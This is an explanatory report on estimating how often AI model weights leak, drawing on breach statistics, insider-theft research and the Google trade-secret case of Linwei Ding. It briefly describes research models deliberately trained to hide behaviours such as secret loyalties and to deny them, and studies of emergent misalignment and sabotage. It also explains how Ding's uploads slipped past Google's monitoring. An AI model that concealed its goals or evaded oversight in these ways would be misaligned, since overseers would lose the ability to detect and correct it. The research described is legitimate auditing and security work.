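# Source-code leaks and data breaches as base rates for the leakage of AI model checkpoints

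## What a base rate for checkpoint leaks has to measure

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes, which training repeatedly adjusts and which help determine the model's output for a given input. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during training, so one model can have many, most of them only partly trained. Anyone with a finished checkpoint and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's servers or permission.

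The companies that build the strongest models keep their checkpoints private, and their security planners want to know how likely a checkpoint is to leak. There is little direct evidence, because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading developer and only a few other models have leaked. Estimates therefore rely on older kinds of loss, such as company data breaches, thefts by employees and leaks of proprietary source code. These estimates easily go wrong, usually because they are vague about what leaked, how many places it could have leaked from, or over what period.

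### What leaks, and by what route

A leak is any event in which a checkpoint, code or data reaches someone not authorised to have it. Checkpoints are a particular worry because a single file holds the result of so much spending. In their 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues concentrated on weights because an attacker who gets them skips the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, while running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

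Checkpoint leaks are also easier to count than leaks of most other secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer's know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. Weights are stored in a definite file, and either an outsider has a copy or none does.

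A checkpoint can leak in three ways. The first is theft, in which an outside hacker or an insider (an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access) deliberately takes a copy they were not given. The second is unauthorised release, in which the developer gives a copy to a tester or an academic under some agreement and the recipient passes it on. Nevo understands the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model this way. The third is accidental publication, in which an employee uploads the wrong folder or makes a private one public. *Recital 115* of the EU's AI Act draws similar distinctions, listing accidental leakage, unauthorised release and model theft among the dangers that security should cover.

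A count of checkpoint leaks should exclude distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs. Distillation can copy much of what a model does without anyone obtaining the model's checkpoint.

### Three kinds of checkpoint

How often a checkpoint leaks must depend on who holds it and how, and three situations differ enough to need separate treatment.

The company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, normally keeps the model's file to itself. It sells access through an online service and has strong commercial reasons to limit who has a copy. There are few such companies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework for frontier models in 2025, which gives a rough idea of how many organisations anyone could observe.

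A customer's fine-tuned model is somebody else's model trained further on the customer's data. Often a hosting company does the training and keeps the resulting weights. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by sending examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which provided access to the resulting model but not its weights. A host may store many such models for different customers, so a single intrusion could expose many checkpoints at once, and the leak rate per host can differ from the rate per checkpoint.

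A misaligned research model is one that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait so that they can study that trait. Researchers also call these models model organisms, by analogy with laboratory mice and fruit flies. Labs or universities usually hold them. Many are small fine-tunes of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and the new part is often just an adapter, a small file of changes that turns the base model into the fine-tuned one.

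Many of these models are public because their makers chose to release them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained adapters on Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further not to admit to it. They released all 56 along with the training data. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, had already rebuilt one of Anthropic's earlier research models on the same Llama base and published it. They expected that making more such models public would speed up auditing research.

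A checkpoint can leak only if its makers have withheld it, and researchers do withhold some. *DACE* (2026) trains one model to attack another in order to strengthen the other's safety training, and its public release leaves out the attacker's weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used its fine-tuned models for evaluation and did not release them. Other models stay private because they are built from private models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built theirs on an internal variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic does not publish.

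The only models that fit two categories are the GPT-4.1 models in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They were misaligned research models, since the study concerned emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples. They were also hosted fine-tunes, since OpenAI had the weights. I count them as hosted fine-tunes because who holds the weights matters more for a leak rate than who made the model.

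### Events divided by exposure

A base rate is the number of times an event happened in a group of past cases, divided by the exposure, or the total opportunity for it to happen. A convenient unit of exposure is the firm-year, which is one organisation observed for one year. Twenty companies observed for three years make 60 firm-years.

A leak rate depends on exposure as well as the number of leaks. In an invented example, a journalist's archive of source-code leaks gained five entries last year. If the archive covers 50 software companies, the rate is 5/50, or 0.1 per firm-year. If it covers 5,000, the rate is 5/5,000, or 0.001. The five entries would be the same in both cases, so studying them more closely wouldn't reveal the rate. We would also need to know how many companies had no leaks.

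The denominator should include only organisations that could have suffered the event. Bakeries, for example, have no checkpoints to leak, so including ten thousand of them would produce a very low rate that does not apply to AI developers.

The numerator should count each leak once, even though people copy and re-upload popular model files and one leak can turn into hundreds of downloads on dozens of sites. File names also do not reliably show what leaked. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compared the contents of public checkpoints from the Pythia family of models and found that widely copied files labelled as the standard 2.8-billion-parameter version held the same weights as a sibling version. The paper caught the mistake by computing a content hash, a short fingerprint of the data in a file. Checking the file's size or whether it loaded would have missed it. A stranger's claim to have posted a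 company's secret model deserves at least as much checking before it is counted.

With a yearly rate in hand, the chance of at least one leak over several years follows from a standard formula. Let r be the rate per firm-year and t the number of years. Cut each year into n short intervals, each with a chance r/n of a leak. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − r/n) multiplied by itself nt times, and as the intervals shrink this approaches exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

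P = 1 − exp(−rt)

For r = 0.05 and t = 5, P = 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%. Adding 5% for each of the five years gives 25%, which is the expected number of leaks per firm (0.25). This is higher than P because it counts a firm with two leaks twice.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that leaks are independent of one another. Organisations tighten security after a scare, and attackers return to places they have got into before, so the result is an approximation. For rates of a few percent, uncertainty about r will usually matter more than the error from these assumptions.

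Published statistics often give the share of firms that had at least one incident in a year, rather than a rate. Solving the same formula for the rate gives r = −ln(1 − P)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. A yearly share of 5% corresponds to a rate of 0.051, which is almost the same, but a share of 40% corresponds to a rate of 0.51, because many of the affected firms will have had more than one incident.

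If each of 12 frontier developers had a leak rate of 0.05 per year, a particular developer would have a 22% chance of a leak over five years, but the chance of at least one leak among the 12 would be 1 − exp(−0.05 × 12 × 5), or about 95%. People who argue over whether "a lab" will lose its weights may therefore be answering different questions. A record with no leaks can also mislead. Observing 12 developers for two years gives 24 firm-years of data, and at a true rate of 0.05 there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no leaks in that time.

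Some numbers can be mistaken for base rates. Nevo, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, supposed that the head of a frontier lab had 50 employees with full access to the weights and was 98% sure of each one's honesty. If the employees act independently, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance that somebody leaks. This is a good argument for a short access list, but the 2% doubt about each employee is an assumption about how well anyone can know a colleague. It is not based on a count of past employees and covers no stated period, so it cannot give a yearly rate.

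### The reference class problem

Even a properly computed base rate depends on which reference class, or group of past cases, the estimator chooses. For example, a developer with 800 staff that keeps one frontier checkpoint on rented cloud servers is a company, a technology company, a cloud customer and a likely target for foreign intelligence services. It also falls at one of the five security levels that Nevo and colleagues use to grade the protection of weights. Each of these classes has its own leak rate, and nothing about the developer determines which class is the right one to use.

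Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it affects other theories of probability as well as frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts should shape the belief, and a theory that leaves this entirely open also leaves it unclear why anyone should act on the resulting number.

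Hájek split the reference class problem into two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is, and he thought that treating every probability as conditional could dissolve it. The chance of a leak given that the holder is a technology company can then differ from the chance given that it is a frontier developer without contradiction, because they are separate quantities. The second question is which of these probabilities a person should rely on when making a decision, and Hájek conceded that it remains. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about probability judgments in single cases: switching from one interpretation of probability to another does not help, because the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain a belief.

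The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other, as with AI companies and companies targeted by state-backed hackers. Narrowness and reliability also conflict, because each narrowing makes the past cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Frontier developers add perhaps a dozen firm-years of data per calendar year, while all companies together add millions, most of them irrelevant.

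There is no general rule for choosing a reference class for checkpoint leaks, but three tests can show how useful a rate borrowed from other incidents is and in which direction it probably errs.

One requirement is that the reference class has a denominator, meaning a known count of how many organisations were exposed and for how long, including those that had no incidents. Lists of notorious hacks nearly always lack this, however carefully their compilers checked each entry.

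It also matters whether the events counted resemble a checkpoint leak. Many definitions of a security incident include an employee opening a fraudulent email or losing a laptop full of customer addresses, but in neither case has a stranger obtained a private file that the company meant to guard. Counting such events pushes the rate up. The route matters too, because a rate for thefts by insiders is of little use for estimating how often someone makes a folder public by mistake.

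The last test is whether many cases are likely to have gone unnoticed or unreported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim of a theft won't find anything missing. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders used a software supplier's updates to plant hidden entry points in 18,000 organisations, and according to Nevo they had undetected access for about 14 months. Companies that do discover a theft may play it down. If people notice and report only a fraction d of leaks, the true rate is the observed rate divided by d. For example, if d is one quarter, an observed rate of 0.01 means a true rate of 0.04. Nobody knows d for checkpoints, and it surely depends on how the leak happens. Posting a model on a public forum reveals the leak, whereas an intelligence service that wants to use a stolen copy has good reason to keep quiet. Any public record will therefore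 overrepresent accidents and thefts that the thieves publicise.

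## What company breach statistics can and cannot say

Published figures for the share of companies that have a data breach in a given year differ widely. A leading study of public records puts it at 9.3%, a British government survey puts it at 43%, and the best-known annual report on breaches gives no such figure. Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an event and different denominators.

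### Incidents in the public record

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, comes closest to giving a base rate in the strict sense. It covers 2008 to 2024 and draws mainly on a commercial database of more than 150,000 security incidents. Zywave, which owns the database, compiles it from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

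Cyentia counts any incident that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information. This includes stolen customer lists, defaced websites, floods of traffic that knock a service offline and accidental system failures. The count excludes failed attacks and misses incidents that never became public.

Cyentia estimated yearly probabilities by counting each organisation's incidents in rolling 12-month windows and fitting a statistical model to the counts. The estimated chance that a typical firm would have at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to about 6% in the mid-2010s and 9.3% in 2024. The 2024 figure corresponds to a rate of 0.098 incidents per firm-year.

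The weak point is the denominator. Nobody knows how many organisations exist in the world, so Cyentia divided by the number that appear in its incident database. It acknowledges this in its methodology appendix and calls the result an upper bound. Earlier editions also gave a lower bound, but Cyentia dropped it, reasoning that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already.

This denominator includes only firms that have had an incident, which raises the estimated rates a good deal. A firm with exactly one incident in the 17 years from 2008 to 2024 has an average rate of 1/17, or 5.9% a year, and no firm with an incident in that period can average less. Cyentia's estimates start below that level and finish above it, roughly as expected if most firms in the database had a single incident and incidents became more common over time.

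The likelihood of having an incident in a year also varied with firm size. Compared with the overall median, it was 0.60 times as high for firms with revenue under $10 million, 1.20 times for those between $1 billion and $10 billion, 2.49 times for those between $10 billion and $100 billion, and 3.46 times for those above $100 billion.

Cyentia's multiples and yearly estimates evidently rest on different baselines, so it is risky to multiply 3.46 by 9.3% and conclude that the very largest firms have a 32% chance of an incident each year. The multiple for the information sector, which includes software firms along with publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies, is 1.55. Multiplying that by 9.3% gives 14%, but Cyentia's direct estimate for the sector in the latest period is 8.4%, slightly below the figure for all firms. For a technology company, 8.4% is the safer number to quote.

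Another of Cyentia's comparisons shows how much the denominator can do. Here the analysts set incidents in each revenue tier against the number of firms that exist in that tier, using business counts from the data company Dun & Bradstreet. The largest firms scored 620 and the smallest 0.53, a gap of more than a thousand to one, whereas the multiples above differ by less than six to one. (The 620 must be a relative score. If it meant 620 incidents per company, the roughly 12,000 incidents recorded each year would be enough for only 19 such companies, and there are more than that.)

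Part of the difference arises because the score counts repeat incidents, while the yearly probability counts only whether a firm had at least one. But the choice of firms probably matters more, because leaving out the millions of small firms that have never had a publicly known incident makes small firms look much riskier than they are. Nearly every giant corporation has had such an incident, so the omission barely changes the result for them. Cyentia's upper bound is therefore probably far too high for an obscure start-up but much closer to the true rate for a famous company.

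### A random sample of British businesses

A survey can avoid this problem by including companies that have had no breaches. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office did this in their *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. The survey left out sole traders and firms with no computers or online presence.

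In this sample, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Among large businesses (at least 250 employees), 69% did. The information and communication sector had the highest rate, at 63%, though only 81 of its firms took part.

These are true yearly figures with a sound denominator, but the event they count is very broad. It includes attempts that never got past a company's defences, so a firm counts if one employee notices a fraudulent email and deletes it. Phishing, which covers such emails and the fake websites they lead to, reached 38% of all businesses. Of the businesses with any breach or attack, 51% had only phishing, which leaves about 21% of all businesses with any other kind. When Ipsos asked what the most disruptive breach or attack had cost, the median answer was £0, and 95% of answers were £4,000 or less.

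Few of these businesses can have lost data or files. Only 19% of those affected, or about 8% of all businesses, reported any negative outcome. The share that lost data can be no higher than this, because negative outcomes include lost data as well as lost money, lost revenue and damage to reputation.

The survey's figures for unauthorised access to files or networks are more useful. One percent of businesses reported such access by their own staff, including accidental access, and 1% reported it by outsiders. Among large businesses, the figures were 6% for staff and 3% for outsiders. The large-business figures are based on 155 companies, so the 3% represents about five of them, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 1% to 7%.

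The survey also shows roughly how much Cyentia's denominator raises its estimate. DSIT and the Home Office calculate that 43% of businesses is about 612,000, so Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses of the kind surveyed. About 12,000 incidents enter the public record worldwide each year. Even if each one had struck a different British business, only about 0.8% of these businesses would have been affected in a year. An ordinary company's yearly chance of an incident that becomes public is therefore well below 1%, and Cyentia's 9.3% describes a much more exposed group.

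### Why Verizon's figures are shares

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecommunications company, covers more than 31,000 incidents at organisations in 145 countries. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which data was confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party, not just exposed. This definition is much closer to a leak than the British survey's "breach or attack", and the breach count would make a good numerator for a leak rate.

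Verizon's count of 22,000 breaches can't be converted into an annual rate per company, because nobody knows how many firm-years it covers. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and Verizon's own investigators. An insurer knows about its customers, and a forensic firm knows about the companies that hired it, but nobody has counted all the organisations whose breaches would have reached a contributor.

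The number of breaches in the collection also depends on how widely Verizon searches. The 2026 edition has far more breaches than earlier ones, but Verizon had taken on new contributors and gathered more data in bulk from ransomware gangs and from public extortion and espionage campaigns. The count could have risen without any company becoming less safe.

What Verizon can offer is shares. A share is the number of breaches of one kind divided by all the breaches in the collection, whereas a rate divides by firm-years. If r is the yearly rate of all breaches and s is the share of one kind, the rate for that kind is:

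r × s

This works only if r and s describe the same sort of event in the same population, and Verizon has no figure for r. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating a share of breaches as an organisation's chance of being attacked. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, featured in 48% of the breaches. That doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack, because the figure leaves out organisations that had no breach or had one without noticing.

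Shares are also a poor guide to trends. The share of breaches involving insiders, meaning staff and contractors, fell from 18% to 12% in a year. Suppose 18 of 100 breaches involve insiders, and the next year there are 50 more ransomware cases and no other change. The insiders' share drops to 18 out of 150, or 12%, even though the number of breaches involving insiders is the same.

Most of that 12% comes from honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Such mistakes account for nearly 9% of all breaches, and deliberate misuse of access accounts for just under 4%. In 60% of the misuse breaches with a known motive, the motive was convenience, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to keep working at home. Financial motives appeared in 33% and espionage in 4%. Studies that follow insiders directly are a better source on employees who mean to steal.

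None of Verizon's data categories closely matches model weights either. The most common, "Internal", appears in 67% of breaches, but it mostly means emails, plans and reports. A stolen checkpoint might be counted in the same category as routine documents such as meeting minutes.

A narrower category, "Secrets", looks more promising. Verizon lists it separately from credentials, so it probably means trade secrets rather than passwords. It appears in 13% of breaches in which outsiders broke in by relatively complex means, and in 27% of breaches through misuse of access. The share varies widely with who is attacking. Among utilities, espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches, and "Secrets" appeared in 68% of breaches. In the information sector, espionage was a motive in 16% of the 1,099 breaches, and "Secrets" was not among the four most common types of data, so its share was at most 24%.

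Source code appears mainly in a different set of records, which come from software that detects employees sending company data where it shouldn't go. In a sample of 858,440 flagged events, source code was by far the most common type of data that employees put into outside AI tools against company policy. These are leaks in the broad sense, but pasting a function into a chatbot exposes far less than losing a whole codebase, so a count of such events would greatly overstate how often companies lose whole codebases.

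### From any attack to one stolen file

The British survey is the best place to see how quickly a headline figure shrinks, because the same companies answered all the questions.

| Event in the past 12 months | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including failed attempts | 43% | 69% |
| Any cyber crime under official counting rules | 19% | 48% |
| Unauthorised access to files or networks by staff | 1% | 6% |
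| Unauthorised access to files or networks by outsiders | 1% | 3% |
| Theft of a closely guarded internal file | no figure | no figure |

Even the second row consists mostly of phishing, and only 3% of businesses had a cyber crime other than phishing. For large businesses, the figure for any attack is 23 times the figure for access by outsiders. Using the 69% as a base rate for checkpoint theft would therefore give a much too high estimate, even before considering anything specific to AI.

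Unauthorised access does not always involve theft. An outsider may get into a network and find nothing, or lock the files without copying them. The survey's figure for unauthorised access by staff also includes people who opened a folder by accident.

If outsiders get into 3% of large businesses a year, and 13% of breaches by intrusion involve trade secrets, as Verizon reports, multiplying the two gives about 0.4% a year. This estimate has two errors, which may not cancel out. The 13% applies to breaches with confirmed disclosure, and some of the access behind the 3% won't have led to any disclosure, which makes the estimate too high. But many large businesses have no trade secret that a hacker would want, and including them in the average makes the estimate too low for a company that has one.

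No dataset gives the chance that an intruder who gets into a company's network will reach and copy the file the company most wants to protect. To measure it, researchers would need a list of companies that held such a file, a record of break-ins at each, and a reliable finding about whether the intruder copied the file. Cyentia and Verizon classify incidents by how they happened or by broad type of data, and neither records whether the victim had such a file. For a checkpoint, the chance could be close to zero if the developer keeps its weights well separated from its office systems, or quite large if the intruder came specifically for them.

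### Which way the biases run

Breach records underrepresent losses like a stolen checkpoint because most breach laws protect people whose personal details leak. A company that loses its customers' addresses usually has to report it, but a company that loses only its own code may not have to unless another rule applies, such as the obligation of listed companies to inform investors. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that its data underrepresents events that trigger no disclosure law. It also attributes the high frequency of incidents at public bodies to their stricter disclosure duties.

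Verizon's figures on mistakes suggest that many leaks of company files go unrecorded. Personal data appears in 23% of all breaches but in 98% of those that employees cause by error. People who misaddress emails or leave online storage open are unlikely to expose personal data almost every time, so mistakes that expose only company files probably rarely reach Verizon's contributors. If so, the record is especially incomplete for accidental publication.

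Newer laws don't necessarily close the gap. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover of at least AUD 3 million to report ransom payments within 72 hours. An AI developer that refused to pay a thief for the return of its weights would have nothing to report under this rule.

Press attention has the opposite effect for well-known companies. Cyentia compared its database with 2024 incidents collected by Feedly, a company that monitors news and other current sources. Among incidents with a known cost, the median loss was $28.5 million in Feedly's collection and $950,000 in Cyentia's own data for the year, evidently because journalists prefer to cover big losses. Large firms are also better at detecting attacks, and DSIT and the Home Office suggest that small businesses may report fewer attacks partly because their monitoring is less sophisticated. Some of the gap between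 large and small firms therefore comes from how visible their incidents are, which makes large firms look worse by comparison. Frontier AI developers get as much press attention as far bigger companies, so the large-firm figures are probably the better match for any leak that becomes detectable from outside.

Undetected theft lowers every figure. Only 30% of British businesses monitor what their users do. Verizon notes that insider misuse is hard to spot because staff are using access they legitimately have, and that reviewing the recent activity of people who resign has uncovered many breaches. Companies that don't do these reviews will tend to record fewer breaches.

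A theft can also drop out of the statistics because the victim can't prove it. In Verizon's 2025 report, 82% of incidents with lost or stolen devices counted as confirmed breaches, and a year later only 17% did. Verizon thinks the drop may be partly because victims could not establish whether anyone had looked at the data. An AI developer that found an intruder on its network but had kept no record of data leaving it would have the same problem, and someone compiling breach statistics cautiously would leave the case out.

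Breach counts can include breaches that never happened. Ransomware gangs publish lists of their victims, and Verizon reports that some gangs reuse old breaches, repost other gangs' victims or invent new ones. When Verizon compared these lists with payments to the gangs' cryptocurrency wallets, the typical gang had been paid by about 9% of the victims it named. Verizon considers that low enough to suggest that a significant part of the lists may be fabricated. The other 91% aren't necessarily fake, because many real victims refuse to pay and some that pay quickly are never listed.

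Counts of stolen guarded files are probably too low, because the biases that hide such thefts seem stronger than those that add them. Headline breach figures, even for the same companies, overstate how often these thefts happen because they include many other kinds of events.

### The rise since 2008

Publicly known incidents in the Cyentia Institute's data rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, while a typical firm's yearly probability of an incident nearly quadrupled. Cyentia links the early rise to large data breaches and the spread of disclosure laws, and the faster growth from about 2019 to ransomware and the pandemic. The numbers levelled off between those periods, which Cyentia attributes to many attackers having switched to slow, discreet methods that kept incidents out of public view.

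If that is right, the curve partly reflects how noisy attackers were and how much companies had to disclose. Ransomware is among the noisiest attacks because the attacker has to contact the victim to get paid. We can't tell from the curve whether quiet thefts have become more or less common.

The trend varied with company size. The yearly probability more than doubled for firms with revenue under $100 million, but fell for those above $100 billion, by a third according to the study's main text and by half according to its summary. Cyentia can only speculate about the reasons, but suggests bigger security budgets and a shift by criminals towards easier targets.

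The British survey shows no recent rise either. The share of businesses reporting a breach or attack was 50% in the 2023/2024 survey and 43% in each of the next two, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. DSIT and the Home Office changed the wording of the main question in 2023/2024, so earlier results aren't comparable. Both Cyentia's rise and the British fall can be real, because the survey mostly records phishing that never enters a public database.

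For a company estimating its risk today, Cyentia's latest figure is a better starting point than an average over all 17 years, which would be about a third lower. However, the most recent months of any such series may be incomplete. Cyentia's count appeared to drop at the end of 2024 because some incidents had not yet reached the official record. Feedly had found more than 3,500 incidents for that quarter, enough to fill the gap.

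All three datasets also stop before 2026. Verizon's ends in October 2025, by which time software flaws had become the most common way into a victim's systems, starting 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. In spring 2026, Verizon advised companies to expect many security patches as AI tools uncovered more such flaws. Attackers can use the same tools, so rates from 2024 and 2025 may already be too low.

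## Theft by insiders, from the research record to the Google and xAI cases

Employees who deliberately steal a guarded file cause only a small share of the breaches that Verizon collects. The most detailed research on them comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has been collecting cases of harm by employees, contractors and business partners since 2002. Its researchers treat theft of intellectual property, such as source code, product designs and business plans, as a separate crime from sabotage, fraud and national security espionage.

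### What the CERT researchers found

In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues examined 48 thefts. They chose cases that occurred in the United States, were prosecuted there, and left enough documents to reconstruct what happened.

About 56% of the thieves held technical jobs, 75% were still employed when they stole, and almost three-quarters had permission to use what they took. None relied on system or database administrator privileges. In 79% of cases the thieves took material from their own area of work, and in 48% they had helped to develop it. They targeted proprietary software or source code in 31% of cases, as often as product designs and formulas and twice as often as customer lists.

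Insiders usually stole material to use in their next job. At the time of the theft, 65% had already accepted a position elsewhere or started a competing company. In 27 of the 48 cases, the insider acted mainly alone. These insiders often seemed to feel entitled to the material, and more than a third had no particular use for it in mind. In the other 21 cases, a leader recruited insiders for a larger purpose, such as founding a rival firm. These thefts took more preparation, partly because just over half of the lead insiders had access to only some of the material they wanted. One asked her supervisor to put her on a sensitive project a few weeks before she left the country with a company laptop.

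Thefts cluster around departures. In the 48 cases, 56% of the insiders stole something within a month of leaving. When Moore, McIntire and colleagues wrote *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (2013), CERT's database held 93 thefts of intellectual property, 26 of which had the right sequence of events and reliable dates. For those 26, the researchers fitted a curve to the number of days between each insider's last known theft and departure, then drew simulated cases from it. They estimated that reviewing a leaver's last 60 days of activity would catch about 70% of these final thefts, while reviewing the last three weeks would catch slightly more than 30%.

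These percentages are rough. The curve fitted the 26 cases poorly by the researchers' own statistical test, and they call the results preliminary. They also included only people who left before anyone discovered the theft. This excludes everyone who stole and stayed, and it probably excludes early thefts more often than late ones, because an early theft gives the employer more time to notice before the thief leaves.

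Companies seldom discovered the thefts through technical monitoring. Non-technical employees noticed 72% of the thefts for which Moore and colleagues could identify the discoverer. Other thefts came to light through tips from customers or the sudden appearance of a new competitor. In one case, former colleagues saw a thief demonstrating a slightly altered version of their employer's software at a trade show. If someone stole a checkpoint and ran it privately, colleagues would have no such chance to discover the theft.

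*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) found 29 cases of insiders stealing for a foreign company or government in a CERT database of more than 700 insider incidents of all kinds. More than 70% of these insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for a domestic organisation. Nearly all planned the theft and tried to hide it, but in the cases where the method is known, nobody used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. Those without access bribed colleagues, used other people's passwords or talked their way in. One engineer sold a manufacturer's secrets for more than five years, and the manufacturer found out only when it interviewed a former employee of the buyer for a job.

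### Why prosecuted cases do not give a rate

A theft enters a collection like CERT's only if the employer notices it, works out who did it and reports it to the authorities, and prosecutors then decide to bring a case. To use invented figures, if employers detected half of all thefts and reported a fifth of those, and prosecutors took up half of the reported cases, 5% of thefts would reach court. Nobody has measured the real fractions, but Moore and colleagues say that organisations regularly fail to detect such thefts or to tie them to a particular person.

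The collection also can't give a rate of theft, because CERT's researchers looked for thieves and had no reason to count the employees who had similar access and took nothing. Dividing the 93 thefts by the whole American workforce, roughly 1.3 billion worker-years over a decade, gives an absurdly low rate of less than one per ten million worker-years. Most of those workers had no access to a valuable secret, and no public record shows how many did.

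Case files are still useful for learning how thefts happen, because a court record can establish what a thief copied, when and how. But the thefts that reach court may not be typical, since careless thieves are easier to catch than careful ones and companies may prefer to settle quietly when a theft would embarrass them. Moore and colleagues say that their findings cannot be generalised with any confidence to other thefts of the same kind.

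Researchers could estimate the rate of insider theft by choosing a group of employees in advance, following them and counting the thefts. Moore and colleagues expect such studies to remain difficult because insider theft is rare. If one person in 10,000 steals a guarded file each year, researchers would need to follow 10,000 people for a year to expect one case.

### The Ponemon survey

Surveys can include incidents that never come to court. The best-known survey on insiders is the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. DTEX, which sells products for managing insider risk, paid for it. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*, the researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at organisations ranging from 500 to more than 75,000 employees, finishing in September 2025.

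These figures average about 21 incidents per organisation, but that is not a typical organisation's rate. Ponemon's sample includes only organisations that had already had a material insider event, just as Cyentia's denominator includes only those that had already had an incident. In the British government's random sample, only 6% of large businesses reported unauthorised access by their own staff.

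The survey also defines an insider incident broadly. In *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, the institute's chairman, Larry Ponemon, says the count includes attacks by outsiders who steal an employee's login details. Most of the rest are mistakes. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* gives an average of 13.8 negligent incidents per organisation a year, leaving about seven for malicious insiders and stolen logins combined. The malicious category covers sabotage, fraud, data theft and unauthorised disclosure, so the published averages cannot show how often an employee took a closely guarded file.

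Ponemon counted 3,269 insider incidents in its 2018 study and 7,490 in its latest, but the number of organisations studied also rose, from 156 to 354. Incidents per organisation barely changed, from 21.0 to 21.2, so the larger total doesn't show that insiders have become more dangerous.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Of the thefts a court has confirmed, the one closest to a stolen checkpoint took place at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helped AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) places his main series of uploads between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In that time he moved more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

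The charges covered Google's AI infrastructure rather than model weights: the design of its own AI chips, its systems for using graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models. Google had restricted this material to employees who needed it for their work, including Ding.

Ding got the files out by copying the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. According to The Wire China, a member of Google's security team explained at the trial that this worked because copying and pasting removed details, such as the author's identifier and the original folder, that Google's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive documents. The software was also recording about six million uploads and downloads a day across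 the company.

Google caught Ding once, for a much smaller upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he sent files (66, according to The Wire China) to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material he held. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

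Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned from outside the company that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. Its investigators then searched his network activity records and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first and nearly eight months after the last. They also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google's system for spotting when an employee's badge and computer were in different places had failed to flag the mismatch. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

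Much of this fits the CERT pattern. Ding stole material he was allowed to use, from his own area of work, while looking for a new job, and Google found out through a tip. The timing fits less well. His last day was to be 5 January 2024, so a review of his final 60 days would have found the 66 files from December but missed the main theft of a thousand or so files. Google could reconstruct that theft only because it still had the older logs.

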